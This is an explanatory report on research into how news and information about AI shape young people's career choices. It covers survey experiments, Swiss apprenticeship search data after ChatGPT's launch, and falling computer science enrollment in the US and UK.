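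Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found no such change in plans among 4,284 US workers. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job, or not finding one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years at 35 percent. Among those who received no information, more fearful workers were also more likely to intend to retrain or switch occupation. But giving a random group a figure for the risk in their occupation had no significant effect on either intention, even when the figure was higher than the worker's own guess. Workers who received a higher figure than they had guessed did become more inclined to join a union and to favor higher taxes and government payments.

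Someone who saw only the first pattern might have concluded that fear makes people retrain. Polls in which anxious students are more likely to be considering a new major could mislead in the same way.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the Germans changed their training plans and the Americans did not. German employment offices may subsidize courses of more than 120 hours, and for some firms they may cover the full cost, while US workers may see no course they can afford. The figure the Germans saw was about tasks, and most of them learned from it that they had been too optimistic. The figure the Americans saw was the average fear that workers in the same occupation had expressed in a 2020 survey, and for many participants it was lower than their own fear. Golin and Rauh do not defend it as a forecast. Some participants read that it came from expert economists at Oxford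 and others read that it was the opinion of people in similar jobs, but the label made little difference.

Information about AI hardly changes some beliefs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which Americans read that AI capable of threatening a wide range of jobs would arrive in either 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the latest. A 34-year difference should matter a great deal to anyone choosing a career, so either the readers did not believe the dates or they did not think the threat applied to them.

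Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) gave employers the same kind of information in *Beliefs about Bots*. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they surveyed German tax advisers and showed some of them official figures that put tax clerks at 100 percent automatable and auditors at 57 percent. The advisers had underestimated these shares, and those who saw them revised their beliefs upward, most for clerks. They also expected higher profits and planned more staff training. They did not change their hiring plans overall, although firms that used AI regularly planned both fewer dismissals and less hiring. Brüll and colleagues also found no change in job advertisements matched to the survey answers.

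This result is more useful than the 100 percent figure to a young person deciding whether to train as a tax clerk. Prospective employers saw that figure, largely accepted it, and kept advertising jobs as before. However, their answers cover only the next few years, and a clerk who starts training now will need work for much longer.

### Why a warning about one job distorts the choice of a field

Students choose among fields of study, but news about AI usually concerns occupations, such as programmers, journalists or radiologists. How students apply the news depends on which jobs they think a field leads to. *What Jobs Come to Mind?* (Conlon and Patel, 2023) shows that these beliefs are badly wrong in a consistent direction.

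In a survey of 9 million first-year US students between 1976 and 2015, 42 percent of those planning to study communications or journalism expected to become writers or journalists. Only 4 percent of graduates in those fields work as either. Among psychology students, 62 percent expected to become counselors, and 21 percent of graduates do. Among art students, 65 percent expected to become artists, and 17 percent of graduates do.

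Students might give such answers because they are confident in their own talent, so Conlon and Patel asked first-year students at Ohio State University about US graduates in general, and about majors other than their own. The errors were similar. The students overestimated the share of journalism graduates who are journalists by 43 percentage points. According to Conlon and Patel, people judge such shares by the examples that come to mind. Most doctors studied biology or something close to it, so doctors are easy to recall when thinking about biology graduates. Managers come from every field, so biology graduates who became managers are hard to recall, even though there are many of them.

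This error can make a warning about AI seem much worse than it is. Suppose a student believes a forecast that AI will eliminate half of all jobs in journalism. If the student also thinks that 47 percent of journalism graduates become journalists, which is the actual 4 percent plus the average error of 43 points, the forecast seems to remove 23.5 jobs for every 100 graduates. The true figure is 2, so the student overestimates the loss almost twelvefold despite understanding the forecast correctly. The error can also give false comfort, because most journalism graduates work in other occupations, which a warning about journalists doesn't cover and some of which may be more exposed to AI than journalism.

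When Conlon and Patel corrected this error by giving a random group of the Ohio State students the true shares, those students tended to move away from the major they had called most likely. The shift was largest, about 7 percentage points, among students who had overestimated their chance of getting the typical job in a major where that job is rare and the alternatives pay poorly. Behavior may also have changed. Students who had overestimated the typical job's share took about half a course less in the subject over the next two semesters than students who had underestimated it, though this result is less certain statistically.

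A newer version of the paper, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Major Stereotypes* (2026), describes the participants as students who had not yet decided on a major. They are probably easier to persuade than most students, since the Loyola Marymount experiment found that facts generally did not sway students who were already certain.

Conlon and Patel also found that students discounted facts about other people when they revised their expectations for themselves. A student may accept that 4 percent of journalism graduates become journalists and still put their own chance at 30 percent. The learning rate can be close to 1 for beliefs about graduates in general but much lower for students' beliefs about their own prospects, which guide their choices. An experiment that measures only beliefs about the job market will therefore overstate how responsive students are.

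### Recent results from Switzerland

In Switzerland, about two-thirds of adolescents enter an apprenticeship after compulsory school and must choose an occupation at around 15. In *Generative AI and Career Choices*, Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) asked more than 7,000 Swiss adolescents to choose three times between two imaginary training programs. The programs differed in salary, opportunities for continuing education, the share of daily tasks done with AI, and the risk that technology would completely replace the occupation within five years.

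This study measures what adolescents want when they know what an occupation offers. It is not an information experiment, because it does not try to correct anyone's beliefs. Since the features vary independently, the researchers can separate two reasons a student might avoid an occupation, fear that AI will eliminate it and dislike of working with AI all day, which a poll mixes together.

Both motives mattered. The adolescents were generally averse to working with AI, girls more than boys. But they welcomed somewhat more AI in a job as long as the total stayed moderate and the risk of replacement did not rise. Opportunities for continuing education also made working with AI more acceptable. If these preferences carry over to real choices, some young people would avoid AI-heavy occupations even if shown that the jobs were secure. It would also be harder to tell whether the drop in searches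 for exposed apprenticeships that other Swiss researchers have found reflects fear of replacement or dislike of working with AI.

*The role of AI use and AI training in school-to-work transitions* (Theiler, Palffy and Backes-Gellner, 2026) tested how mentioning AI in apprenticeship descriptions affects the intention to apply. On a large Swiss apprenticeship platform, 3,347 users saw a vacancy in IT support, medical assistance or office administration. One version mentioned only established ways of working, another emphasized the use of AI, and a third also offered systematic training in AI. Mentioning AI reduced the intention to apply in IT support and medical assistance but not in office administration. Offering training removed the whole effect in IT support and part of it in medical assistance.

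A simple fear of exposure to AI does not easily explain this pattern. Office administration consists largely of the document work that language AI does well, yet it is the one occupation where mentioning AI made no difference. Theiler and colleagues relate the pattern to gender, since IT support attracts mostly boys, medical assistance mostly girls, and office work both. But the three occupations differ in many other ways, and three are too few to tell which difference is responsible. For instance, applicants for office jobs may already have assumed that the work involved AI.

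In the trial's public registration, *Information intervention on „AI use in occupations“ and occupational interest*, Backes-Gellner, Palffy and Theiler (2025) planned to invite all of about 55,000 active users and expected 7 to 9 percent to respond. The 3,347 participants are about 6 percent of 55,000. Random assignment makes the comparison between versions fair within this group, but adolescents who answer a survey about apprenticeships may be more engaged in their search, and easier or harder to discourage, than those who ignore it.

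### Trials without results

Four trials registered in 2026 should fill some of the gaps in the evidence, but none has posted results. Economists often register an experiment before they collect the data so that they cannot later pick whichever outcome looks interesting.

In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, Cullen et al. (2026) are running an experiment in Denmark that separates beliefs about how exposed a field is to AI from beliefs about whether exposure is good or bad for the people in it. Earlier studies combined the two. The participants are adults who are about to finish high school or did so in the past three years. Half read that exposure to AI may improve job opportunities, and the other half read that it may worsen them. Independently of which message they read, half learn what share of tasks AI can already perform on its own in each of two fields they are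 considering, while the other half receive no information about their fields.

In the registration's example, someone choosing between gardening and economics might learn that gardening is less exposed to AI than they had thought. That should favor gardening if they believe exposure destroys jobs, and economics if they believe it creates better ones. If the effect of the field-specific figures differs between these two narratives, students' reactions to an exposure ranking will depend on what they believe exposure does to jobs, which the ranking doesn't show. The researchers are emailing more than 100,000 people and may link the answers to records of applications and enrollment.

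*Adapting to AI* (Chuan et al., 2026) has the longest follow-up period. The researchers aim to recruit 3,000 undergraduates at a large US state university. Half explore an interactive ranking of occupations by AI exposure and can question a chatbot about it. The others see the same occupations in alphabetical order and talk to a chatbot that gives general career advice. The researchers will use university records to track both groups' courses, majors and graduation, and will then follow their employment until 2036. If plans change, the researchers will not be able to tell whether the ranking or the chatbot was responsible.

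Even 3,000 students may be too few to detect a small effect. The registration gives 0.072 standard deviations as the smallest effect the trial can detect, but a simple comparison of two groups of 1,500 would find an effect of that size statistically significant only about half the time. To meet the usual standard of an 80 percent chance, the effect would have to be about 0.10 standard deviations. If 20 percent of students would change majors anyway, that means a rise to 24 percent. The researchers can detect smaller effects by adjusting for what students planned beforehand, but they would probably still miss a shift of 1 or 2 percentage points.

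Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, reach students before college, with about 1,500 participants in 40 classrooms at two Chinese high schools. They assign whole classrooms to read either about AI and future work or about choosing a major in general. This stops the information from spreading to the comparison group through classmates, but it costs precision, because students in the same room resemble each other. With 37.5 students per room and a modest correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the sample is worth only as much as

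1,500 ÷ (1 + 36.5 × 0.05) ≈ 530

independent students. The main outcome is whether a student's intended major changes. Unless the researchers also report the direction of the change, the result will be as ambiguous as Gallup's 16 percent.

*Career Choices under Incomplete Information* (Lorenz and Meyer, 2026) compares how university students in Germany respond to information about AI and to ordinary information about the job market. The researchers can contact about 14,000 students and expect 1,000 to 3,000 to answer. One group learns how much demand there is for graduates of its field, another learns how exposed its desired occupation is to AI, a third learns both, and a fourth answers questions about recent coursework. Students who learn both may have to weigh high exposure to AI against strong demand for graduates, as they would outside the experiment. Participants also choose between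 hypothetical job offers, which lets the researchers calculate how much salary a student would give up for less exposure to AI. The researchers plan to use follow-up surveys and official records to find out what jobs the students get.

Researchers may also finish a registered trial and never publish the results. In *AI and Labour Market Expectations*, Yang, Zhu and Zhu (2023) planned to show 2,160 vocational students videos about either language models or another topic, then track their internships and first jobs. They finished collecting data in June 2024, but the registration still listed no paper or findings when they last updated it in December 2025. The delay could have many causes, but researchers often find it harder to publish an experiment that found no effect. If several trials that found no effect stay unpublished, the published ones will exaggerate how easily information changes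 students' beliefs and plans.

### How these experiments mislead

A student who reads that AI threatens accountants and then answers a second question about majoring in accounting can guess what the researchers are looking for, and some students will answer accordingly. Giving the comparison group a neutral text does not solve this problem, because only the students who read about AI receive the hint. In *Anticipating AI*, a trial on beliefs about AI progress and decisions about learning, Fossett et al. (2026) have hidden almost the entire design from the public registry until the study is over, so that participants cannot discover its purpose. The trial has no results yet.

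Another safeguard is to measure actions that take effort. The Swiss platform study offered participants a link to more information about the occupation, Conlon and Patel counted courses, and Brüll and colleagues counted job advertisements. Effects have tended to weaken or vanish on these measures. In the study by Lergetporer and colleagues, stated training plans rose but requests for information did not, as one would expect if some respondents were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

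Huseynov measured students' beliefs only minutes after they had read the text, and the effect of a single paragraph may fade over the following months as they hear more about AI. The comparison group also hears news about AI, so the two groups may become more alike even if the information had a lasting effect on those who received it first. A trial that finds no difference after two years would therefore not prove that beliefs about AI are unimportant. Other kinds of career information can have lasting effects. *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages* (de Koning, Dur and Fouarge, 2026) found effects in Dutch records up to seven years later.

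The Dutch researchers could give students recorded data on what occupations pay, but there are no such data on how many accountants firms will hire in 2031. The experiments on AI have used a magazine's speculation, the average fear of other workers, and estimates of which tasks a machine could do. Exposure scores vary with the model that produces them, and the Economic Innovation Group notes that the content of both degrees and jobs may change in response to AI. The effects so far are also in dispute. In an article from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, researchers describe a decline in young people's entry into exposed occupations that is too small to be statistically significant.

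When the information is contested, the learning rate no longer measures learning. A student who reads that an occupation is 100 percent automatable and barely reacts has a rate near 0, but may have judged the figure better than a student who fully accepts it. The Danish trial also raises an ethical problem. It randomly assigns people who are about to choose an education to read either a hopeful or a gloomy account of AI, and at most one of these can be right about a given person's field. If the trial changes enrollment, some participants will have chosen differently because of the account they were randomly assigned.

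Plans also fail for reasons unrelated to belief. A nursing program may be full, a would-be apprentice may not find a firm, and a student who wants to leave computer science may have too many credits to start again. Suppose information changes the intentions of 7 students in 100, the largest shift that Conlon and Patel found in any group. If half of them still have the new plan at enrollment, and four-fifths of those get a place, fewer than 3 in 100 end up in a different field. That would be a large movement across a country's students, but Chuan et al. would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

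## Finding a reaction in behavior: Swiss apprenticeship searches after ChatGPT

Three economists at the University of Bern produced the earliest evidence of young people acting on the news about AI. They used data from Switzerland's official careers platform, which records every search for an apprenticeship vacancy. A search takes little effort, but people do it for their own purposes and not to please a researcher.

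Swiss teenagers who enter an apprenticeship pick one of about 240 occupations and spend three or four years learning it. Apprenticeships start in late summer, and the search begins about a year earlier. Firms sign the first contracts in October or November, and signings peak in the spring. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, when many teenagers hoping to start in 2023 were still deciding.

### ChatGPT's launch as a news shock

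Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023), in *This Time It's Different*, treat the launch of ChatGPT as a news shock, a sudden change in what people know that almost nobody expected. Swiss media began covering ChatGPT only on the day of its release. Coverage then grew quickly, and many articles gave practical examples of work it could replace. If nothing else changed at the same time, a sudden change in apprenticeship searches at that date must be a response to the news.

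The data give the number of searches for each occupation, in each of the 26 cantons (the Swiss states), on each day from January 2021 to June 2023. That makes about 4.6 million observations. Most Swiss training firms advertise on the platform and leave their contact details there, so a search suggests firmer interest than a Google query about an occupation would. The main regression is

log of searches = b × after launch + month + year + occupation + day of the week + holidays

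where "after launch" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The month term removes the yearly cycle of the apprenticeship market, the year term removes differences in the number of school leavers, and the occupation term removes differences in popularity. What remains is b, which converts to a percentage as eᵇ − 1. Goller and colleagues estimate b at −0.079, and e⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁹ − 1 is −0.076, or 7.6 percent fewer searches. School holidays reduce searches by about 9 percent in the same regression.

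A placebo test repeated the analysis with a false launch date in the weeks before the real one. The estimates were close to zero, so searches were not already falling. Searches dropped immediately after the true date, and the drop grew over the first weeks.

### Which occupations lost the most searches

Results for different kinds of work vary widely around the average. Goller and colleagues grouped the occupations by whether their tasks are mainly manual or cognitive, and routine or non-routine, and estimated b for each group. The numbers of occupations below are calculated from the number of observations in each group.

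| Main type of task | Occupations | b | Change in searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 196 | −0.079 | −7.6% |
| Manual | 141 | −0.054 | −5.3% |
| Routine manual | 46 | −0.030 | −3.0% |
| Non-routine manual | 95 | −0.065 | −6.3% |
| Cognitive | 55 | −0.142 | −13.2% |
| Routine cognitive | 20 | −0.184 | −16.8% |
| Non-routine cognitive | 35 | −0.118 | −11.1% |

Cognitive occupations make up just over a quarter of the list but account for about half of the average fall in searches. The drop of almost 17 percent for routine cognitive work is the most striking figure but the least certain. It is based on only 20 occupations, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 27 percent. The gap between cognitive and manual work is more certain, at more than two and a half times its standard error.

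Searches for manual occupations fell too. Had teenagers simply turned from office jobs to manual ones, those searches should have risen.

The fall in searches also varied with the school subjects an occupation requires. Goller and colleagues used official profiles written for schools and career advisers to divide occupations into quarters by their requirements in each subject. Searches fell by 14 percent in the quarter with the highest requirements in the local language and by 5 percent in the quarter with the lowest. For foreign languages the figures were 15 and 5 percent. For mathematics, searches fell more where requirements were lowest (12 percent) than where they were highest (6 percent). One would expect this pattern from people who had seen the first ChatGPT, which wrote fluently but often got sums wrong. However, occupations that require a lot of language often require little mathematics,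 so the language and mathematics results may largely reflect the same pattern.

Searches did not fall more where older forecasts had predicted more automation. They fell by about 7 percent in the occupations that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne rated most at risk from computers in a 2017 study, and by 11 percent in those rated safest. Measures of exposure to software, robots and AI that Michael Webb published in 2019 gave similar results. Goller and colleagues offer two explanations. Young people may have already known about the old risks and learned nothing new about those jobs from ChatGPT, or they may have concluded that AI now threatened a different set of occupations. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on language, because only 17 occupations are in the safest group and the difference between 7 and 11 percent is within the margin of error.

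The revised version of *This time it's different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2025) adds that the searches matched the newer ratings of exposure to AI and language models before those ratings existed. Teenagers seem to have recognized quickly which work a chatbot could do.

### How much of the drop ChatGPT explains

The news reached the whole country at once, and no occupation was clearly unaffected, so the study has no untreated group to show how searches would have changed without ChatGPT. Manual occupations are the nearest substitute. Subtracting their b from that of cognitive occupations gives −0.142 + 0.054 = −0.088, which means searches for cognitive occupations fell by about 8.4 percent relative to manual ones. Goller and colleagues put this difference-in-differences comparison in an appendix because general uncertainty about which skills would last may have reduced manual searches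 too.

The manual group is not a clean comparison, but the gap between cognitive and manual searches is still better evidence than the 7.6 percent. A slow season, trouble with the website or a general move to other platforms would affect all occupations, so it would have little effect on the gap. If worry about AI also held down manual searches, the gap understates the effect on cognitive ones. The gap would be misleading if something unrelated to AI had reduced searches for office jobs in particular, for example if firms or applicants in that field had moved to a private platform that winter.

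All of 2023 came after the launch, so if the year term follows calendar years, it absorbs whatever was different about 2023. The overall estimate, b, then depends almost entirely on whether searches in December 2022 were weaker, relative to the rest of the year, than in December 2021. Anything else unusual about either month also affects b, and December 2021 was still during the pandemic. The placebo test can't rule this out because it covers the weeks before December. The small standard error doesn't help much either, because it treats the occupations as separate evidence even though they all went through the same December.

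Goller and colleagues answer several other objections. They control for school and public holidays, which matters because the launch was so close to Christmas. Firms did not advertise significantly more or fewer places after the launch, and controlling for the number of vacancies leaves b at −0.082. The 2025 version adds a "difference-in-discontinuity" design, which normally compares the jump at one date with the jump at the same date in other years and so deals with much of the seasonal problem. They still report a strong decline in the short and medium term.

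Converting b to a percentage is also difficult because zero has no logarithm. The data include every combination of occupation, canton and day, and on many days nobody in a small canton searches for, say, an organ builder apprenticeship. *Too shocked to search* (Goller and Wolter, 2021), an earlier study of the same platform by two of the economists, added 1 to every count. If the 2023 paper did the same, popular occupations weigh more heavily in its result. When an occupation drops from 20 searches a day to 18, its logged figure falls by 0.10. When an occupation drops from one search on 10 days in every 100 to one search on 9, it also loses 10 percent of its searches, but its average logged figure falls by only 0.007. Part of the gap between cognitive and manual work could therefore arise because cognitive occupations, which include the widely offered commercial apprenticeship, attract more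 searches. A model of the raw counts would settle this. Goller and Wolter ran one as a check in 2021, but the 2023 paper does not report one.

The data also count searches, not people, so an 8 percent fall might mean that fewer young people were looking or that the same number were looking less often. Parents, teachers and firms use the platform too. Nobody asked the searchers for their reasons, so part of the drop may come from the dislike of working with AI that Gschwendt and colleagues found.

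### From searches to signed contracts

Apprenticeship searches can fall sharply without a lasting drop in contracts, since a teenager who hesitates in December may still sign in April. Goller and Wolter found that searches dropped by up to 40 percent during the first pandemic shutdown in spring 2020, and fewer young people signed contracts in those months. By August the number of contracts had caught up with the previous year's, partly because firms had filled more than 60 percent of the 2020 places before the shutdown.

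The 2023 paper relies on a study of vocational championships to argue that a change in searches can have lasting consequences. *Reaching for Gold!* (Goller and Wolter, 2023) found that after a young Swiss competitor won gold at WorldSkills, an international contest in trades from bricklaying to pastry-making, searches for the winner's occupation rose by about 7 percent. The number of new contracts in such occupations rose by about 2.5 percent the following year.

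The effect on searches was measured after the medals of 2022, and the effect on contracts after those of 2013, 2015 and 2017. The effect on contracts is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and both effects appeared only in cantons where apprenticeships are less popular. A medal also draws applicants toward one occupation, whereas ChatGPT disrupted searches for nearly all occupations at once.

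If the ratio held anyway, a 7.6 percent fall in searches would mean about 2.7 percent fewer contracts. Some 76,000 people entered vocational training in 2024, according to gfs.bern's *Nahtstellenbarometer August 2025* (2025), a survey of school leavers and firms for the Swiss government, so the loss would be roughly 2,000 contracts a year. But the 2025 version of the ChatGPT study found that the fall in searches did not reduce the number of signed contracts. It did find signs that applicant quality had declined, particularly among commercial employees, who train for general office work in Switzerland's most widely offered apprenticeship.

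These results fit together if there were more applicants than places. If two of ten applicants for a place lose interest, the firm still fills it, though perhaps with a weaker candidate if those two had good grades and other options. Commercial and IT apprenticeships were still competitive in October 2025, when *Der Druck auf Teenager bei der Lehrstellensuche steigt* (Rösli and Schlatter, 2025) reported that applicants had to start early and put in a lot of time. On this reading, ChatGPT changed who trained for office work more than how many did. However, a general drift of strong pupils toward academic schooling could have had the same effect on candidate quality even without AI.

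### Apprenticeship figures since then

National totals show no collapse in apprenticeships in the years that followed. In 2025 firms offered about 87,000 places, of which 13 percent were still empty in August, according to Swissinfo. In 2026 they offered about 86,000 and filled 88 percent, and 49 percent of school leavers went straight into vocational training, almost the same share as a year earlier (SBFI's *Berufseinstieg 2026* (2026), a release from the government's education secretariat). These totals are evidence against a general move away from apprenticeships, but they can't show whether young people are avoiding occupations exposed to AI, because the totals would stay the same if thousands swapped one occupation for another.

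Reports on particular occupations give little sign that young people are avoiding those exposed to AI. Organisator's *Annual review of the apprenticeship market in 2025* (2025) reports that interactive media designer was the most sought-after apprenticeship on Yousty, a private platform, in the second half of 2025, although image-generating AI can already do part of that job. The review lists commercial administration among the fields with many places left, but it also lists retail and health care, where the work is much harder to automate. In August 2026, Bilanz's *Gen Z und FOBO* (2026) reported that apprentices were rushing into heavily threatened occupations despite their fear of AI. Popularity in a single year cannot show whether an occupation would have been more popular without ChatGPT, which researchers try to estimate from the search data.

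Swiss building firms haven't gained much from AI's reputation as a threat to desk work either. Baublatt's *Lehrlingsmangel in Bau und Industrie trotz KI* (2026) describes a shortage of apprentices in construction and industry, as more young people choose general schooling. *Immer weniger Jugendliche machen eine Lehre* (Lercher, 2026) reports that strong pupils in particular are turning away from apprenticeships. AI may have strengthened this trend, since staying in general education is a sensible way to put off choosing an occupation when the future of many is unclear. But Swiss employers also blame a wider preference for academic study and the low appeal of some trades.

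Firms and apprentices in Germany signed about 476,000 new apprenticeship contracts in the year to September 30, 2025, some 10,000 fewer than a year earlier and 49,000 fewer than in 2019, according to *Die wirtschaftliche Schwäche hinterlässt deutliche Spuren* (2026), from IAB, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency. Much of the decline since 2019 came before ChatGPT, since the total had already fallen to about 467,500 in the pandemic year of 2020. The institute's explanation, given in the title, is the weak economy.

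## Reading the fall in computer science enrollment

In Switzerland, fewer searches did not lead to fewer apprenticeship contracts, but in the United States, enrollment itself has dropped in computer science. The number of undergraduates majoring in it at four-year colleges fell by 8.1 percent, or about 54,000 students, between fall 2024 and fall 2025. *The hottest college major hit a wall. What happened?* (Ovide and Van Dam, 2026) reports that no major field had lost as many students in a single year since at least 2020. AI is an obvious possible cause because it now writes a large share of the code that these students hoped to be paid to write, but technology layoffs, immigration policy, crowded departments and new degree programs also changed the numbers during the same period.

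### The national figures

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center (the Clearinghouse) collects records from colleges that enroll about 97 percent of US students. It releases first estimates each autumn in *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* and final figures in January. The final fall 2025 figures below come from the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026), and the spring figures come from the Clearinghouse's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). Both sets of figures cover "computer and information sciences", a broader group than computer science alone.

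| Change from a year earlier | Four-year colleges, undergraduate | Two-year colleges | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025, final | −8.1% | – | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026, final | −8.4% | −11.2% | – |
| Fall 2026, preliminary | −12.4% | −12.3% | −10.4% |

The fall 2025 and spring 2026 figures each compare a term with the same term a year earlier, so they largely describe the same loss, and adding them would count it twice. The two fall figures can be multiplied together. If the preliminary one holds, four-year colleges now have about 80.5% as many computing majors as in fall 2024 (0.919 × 0.876 ≈ 0.805), a drop of almost a fifth in two years.

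The 3.6 percent decline reported for fall 2025 covers only a small group of colleges that award some bachelor's degrees but mainly two-year associate degrees, as the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) shows. News reports often present it as a national figure, but it was the smallest decline of any group. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Computer science enrollment is plunging*, compares it with the 8.4 percent decline at four-year colleges in spring 2026, which makes the decline seem to have more than doubled within months. The rate of decline at four-year colleges barely changed between the two terms.

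The fall 2026 figures are preliminary. *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) reports that only about 46 percent of institutions, with nearly eight million students, had submitted data by October. A year earlier, the estimated change in computing enrollment at four-year colleges was revised from −7.7 percent to a final −8.1 percent, and estimated growth in all enrollment from 2 percent to 1 percent. A similar revision in January would still leave a double-digit decline in computing. Part of the steeper decline reflects a general slowdown, since the first estimate of undergraduate enrollment growth was 2.4 percent for 2025 and 0.6 percent for 2026. That slowdown of about 2 points is less than half of the 4.7 points by which the decline in computing deepened.

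Some reports use a narrower count. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), also using Clearinghouse data, reports that enrollment in four-year computer science programs fell 11 percent, from 232,539 students in 2024 to 206,442 in 2025. If these students are a subset of the broader group, enrollment in the rest of computing fell about 6 percent.

### Fewer entrants and record graduating classes

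Total enrollment responds slowly to a change in students' plans. If a program has four classes of equal size and the entering class shrinks by 12 percent, total enrollment falls by only 3 percent that year. It falls by about as much in each of the next three years, even if no later class shrinks further. A single drop in the size of the entering class can therefore cause several years of decline. But this decline has sped up, which means that even fewer students are entering or that more are leaving.

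The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of North American university departments, counts new majors separately from total enrollment. In 83 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025, the number of new computer science majors peaked at 23,712 in 2024 and fell 12.9 percent to 20,664 in 2025, which was still 19 percent more than in 2020. Total enrollment fell 4.1 percent to 122,555, while bachelor's degrees rose 12.8 percent to a record 32,266.

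Compared with the year before, the departments took in about 3,000 fewer new majors and graduated about 3,700 more. Unless many more students than usual also left the major, over half of the swing from growth to decline came from the record classes of the early 2020s graduating. Fear of AI had little to do with those graduations, since most of the students chose the field before or soon after ChatGPT appeared.

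The 12.9 percent fall depends on which departments are in the sample. In a larger group of 95 units that reported new majors in both 2024 and 2025, the number of new bachelor's students across all computing fields rose by 1.2 percent. Computer engineering and information programs could not have made up the difference. Computer science accounts for about 82 percent of bachelor's enrollment in the survey, so if new majors are split similarly, the other two fields would have needed to grow by about two-thirds in one year. More likely, departments outside the group of 83 did much better.

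The number of computer science graduates is only starting to fall. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14 percent (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Most of those graduates would have chosen their major in 2023 or 2024.

### When colleges limit places

Enrollment can also fall because a college is turning students away. The University of California, a public university system, had 12,652 computer science majors in fall 2025. According to TechSpot, that was 6 percent fewer than in 2024 and 9 percent fewer than two years before. Newspapers described this as the first such decline since the dot-com bust and linked it to AI.

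The number of computer science majors at UC Berkeley fell by 21 percent because the campus chose to shrink the program. California Magazine's *Major Issue* reports that Berkeley cut its admission targets for the major from fall 2022 and restricted access to most advanced courses. Jelani Nelson, who chairs the department, blames the cost of teaching assistants, whose pay rose to as much as $80 an hour after a labor ruling in 2020. Nelson expects the number of graduates to drop from 1,029 in 2025 to about 350 in 2027. Since the program graduated over a thousand students in one year, a 21 percent drop means it lost at least 200 majors, while the whole University of California system lost about 800. Assuming that both figures refer to the same year, Berkeley accounts for at least a quarter of the system's decline.

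Total enrollment across Berkeley's computer science program, its data science program and its combined degree in electrical engineering and computer science grew by nearly a thousand students between 2020 and 2025. Applications to these programs rose by almost 25 percent over the same period but dipped slightly in the last two years, so demand may have weakened a little even there.

### Course enrollments and high-school exams

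Counts of majors leave out students who have not declared one. If worried students put off the decision, the number of majors falls even though nobody has left the field. Course enrollments avoid this problem. Light has collected data on 50 million course sections since 1996 at 1,019 US colleges, which enroll 58 percent of students at nonprofit four-year institutions. In 2025–26, computer science's share of course enrollment fell for the first time in about two decades, and enrollments in the subject fell about 4.6 percent at the average school, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*.

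The 4.6 percent fall in course enrollment is consistent with the Clearinghouse's 8.1 percent, because physics and economics students also take programming courses and because the 4.6 percent is an average across schools, which gives small colleges the same weight as large ones. Course enrollment remains above its 2022 level. Light does not attribute the fall to AI and lists five possible causes: a weaker market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, weaker preparation in mathematics, demographic changes linked to immigration, and the growth of data science.

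A decline may show up first in introductory courses. At Williams College in Massachusetts, computer science course enrollments fell from 881 in 2024 to 645 in 2026, mainly because fewer students took introductory courses, the department's chair told MarketWatch. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 seniors but only 34 juniors are majoring in computer science.

The decline begins before college. Many American high-school students take Advanced Placement exams, which can earn them college credit. The number of students taking the programming exam, Computer Science A, peaked at 98,136 in 2024 and fell by about 17 percent over the next two years, according to Tech Unpacked. The number taking a broader computing exam that requires less programming fell by about 7 percent, while the numbers taking biology, chemistry and introductory physics each rose by more than 10 percent. Admission limits at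 Berkeley and the relabeling of college degrees cannot directly explain why fewer high-school students are taking the programming exam.

### British applications

British data help rule out some explanations. Students there usually apply for a particular subject before they start university, so applications measure demand whether or not a department has enough places. By June 2023, British 18-year-olds had made a record 94,870 applications for computing courses, 9.5 percent more than a year earlier, according to *UK 18-year-olds make record number of applications for computing courses* (2023) from UCAS, the UK's shared admissions service. UCAS's chief executive attributed the increase to the rise of digital technology and AI.

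The service's figures give that explanation little support. Applications had risen by 22 percent the year before, when ChatGPT did not yet exist, and growth slowed in 2023, as AI became widely known. That year, applications to AI courses grew by 4 percent, compared with 11 percent for computer science and 16 percent for software engineering.

Applications for computing degrees fell by 10 percent in 2025, according to BCS, the professional body for IT in Britain. Applications for AI degrees rose by 12 percent among men and 15 percent among women, but accounted for only 5 percent of all computing applications. For every 100 computing applications in 2024, about 4 were for AI degrees. In 2025 there were 90, including about 4.5 for AI. The rise in AI applications therefore offset about a twentieth of the fall in other computing applications.

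Smart's *Reading the Trends*, written for UCAS, reports that applications for computing had dropped by another 13,960 by the main deadline in January 2026, the largest fall of any subject group. Applications for engineering and technology increased by 33,640, the largest rise. That gain was more than twice computing's loss, so most of it must have come from elsewhere. The number of applicants also rose by 3.1 percent. Each can apply for up to five courses, so the 13,960 applications could represent fewer than 3,000 people.

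International applicants to British universities increased by 5.1 percent in the same year, so a shortage of foreign students cannot explain the British fall. A shortage of places cannot explain it either. A weak market for junior developers and fear of AI both remain possible explanations.

### Where 54,000 students might have gone

In the United States, many of the students missing from computer science may have chosen a related field. Sarah Karamarkovich, a researcher at the Clearinghouse, pointed Ovide and Van Dam to data science and data analytics, two majors that together had more than 35,000 students in fall 2025. (The Clearinghouse's total of nearly 80,000 includes graduate students.) Engineering enrollment also grew by 7.3 percent, which seems to mirror the fall in computing.

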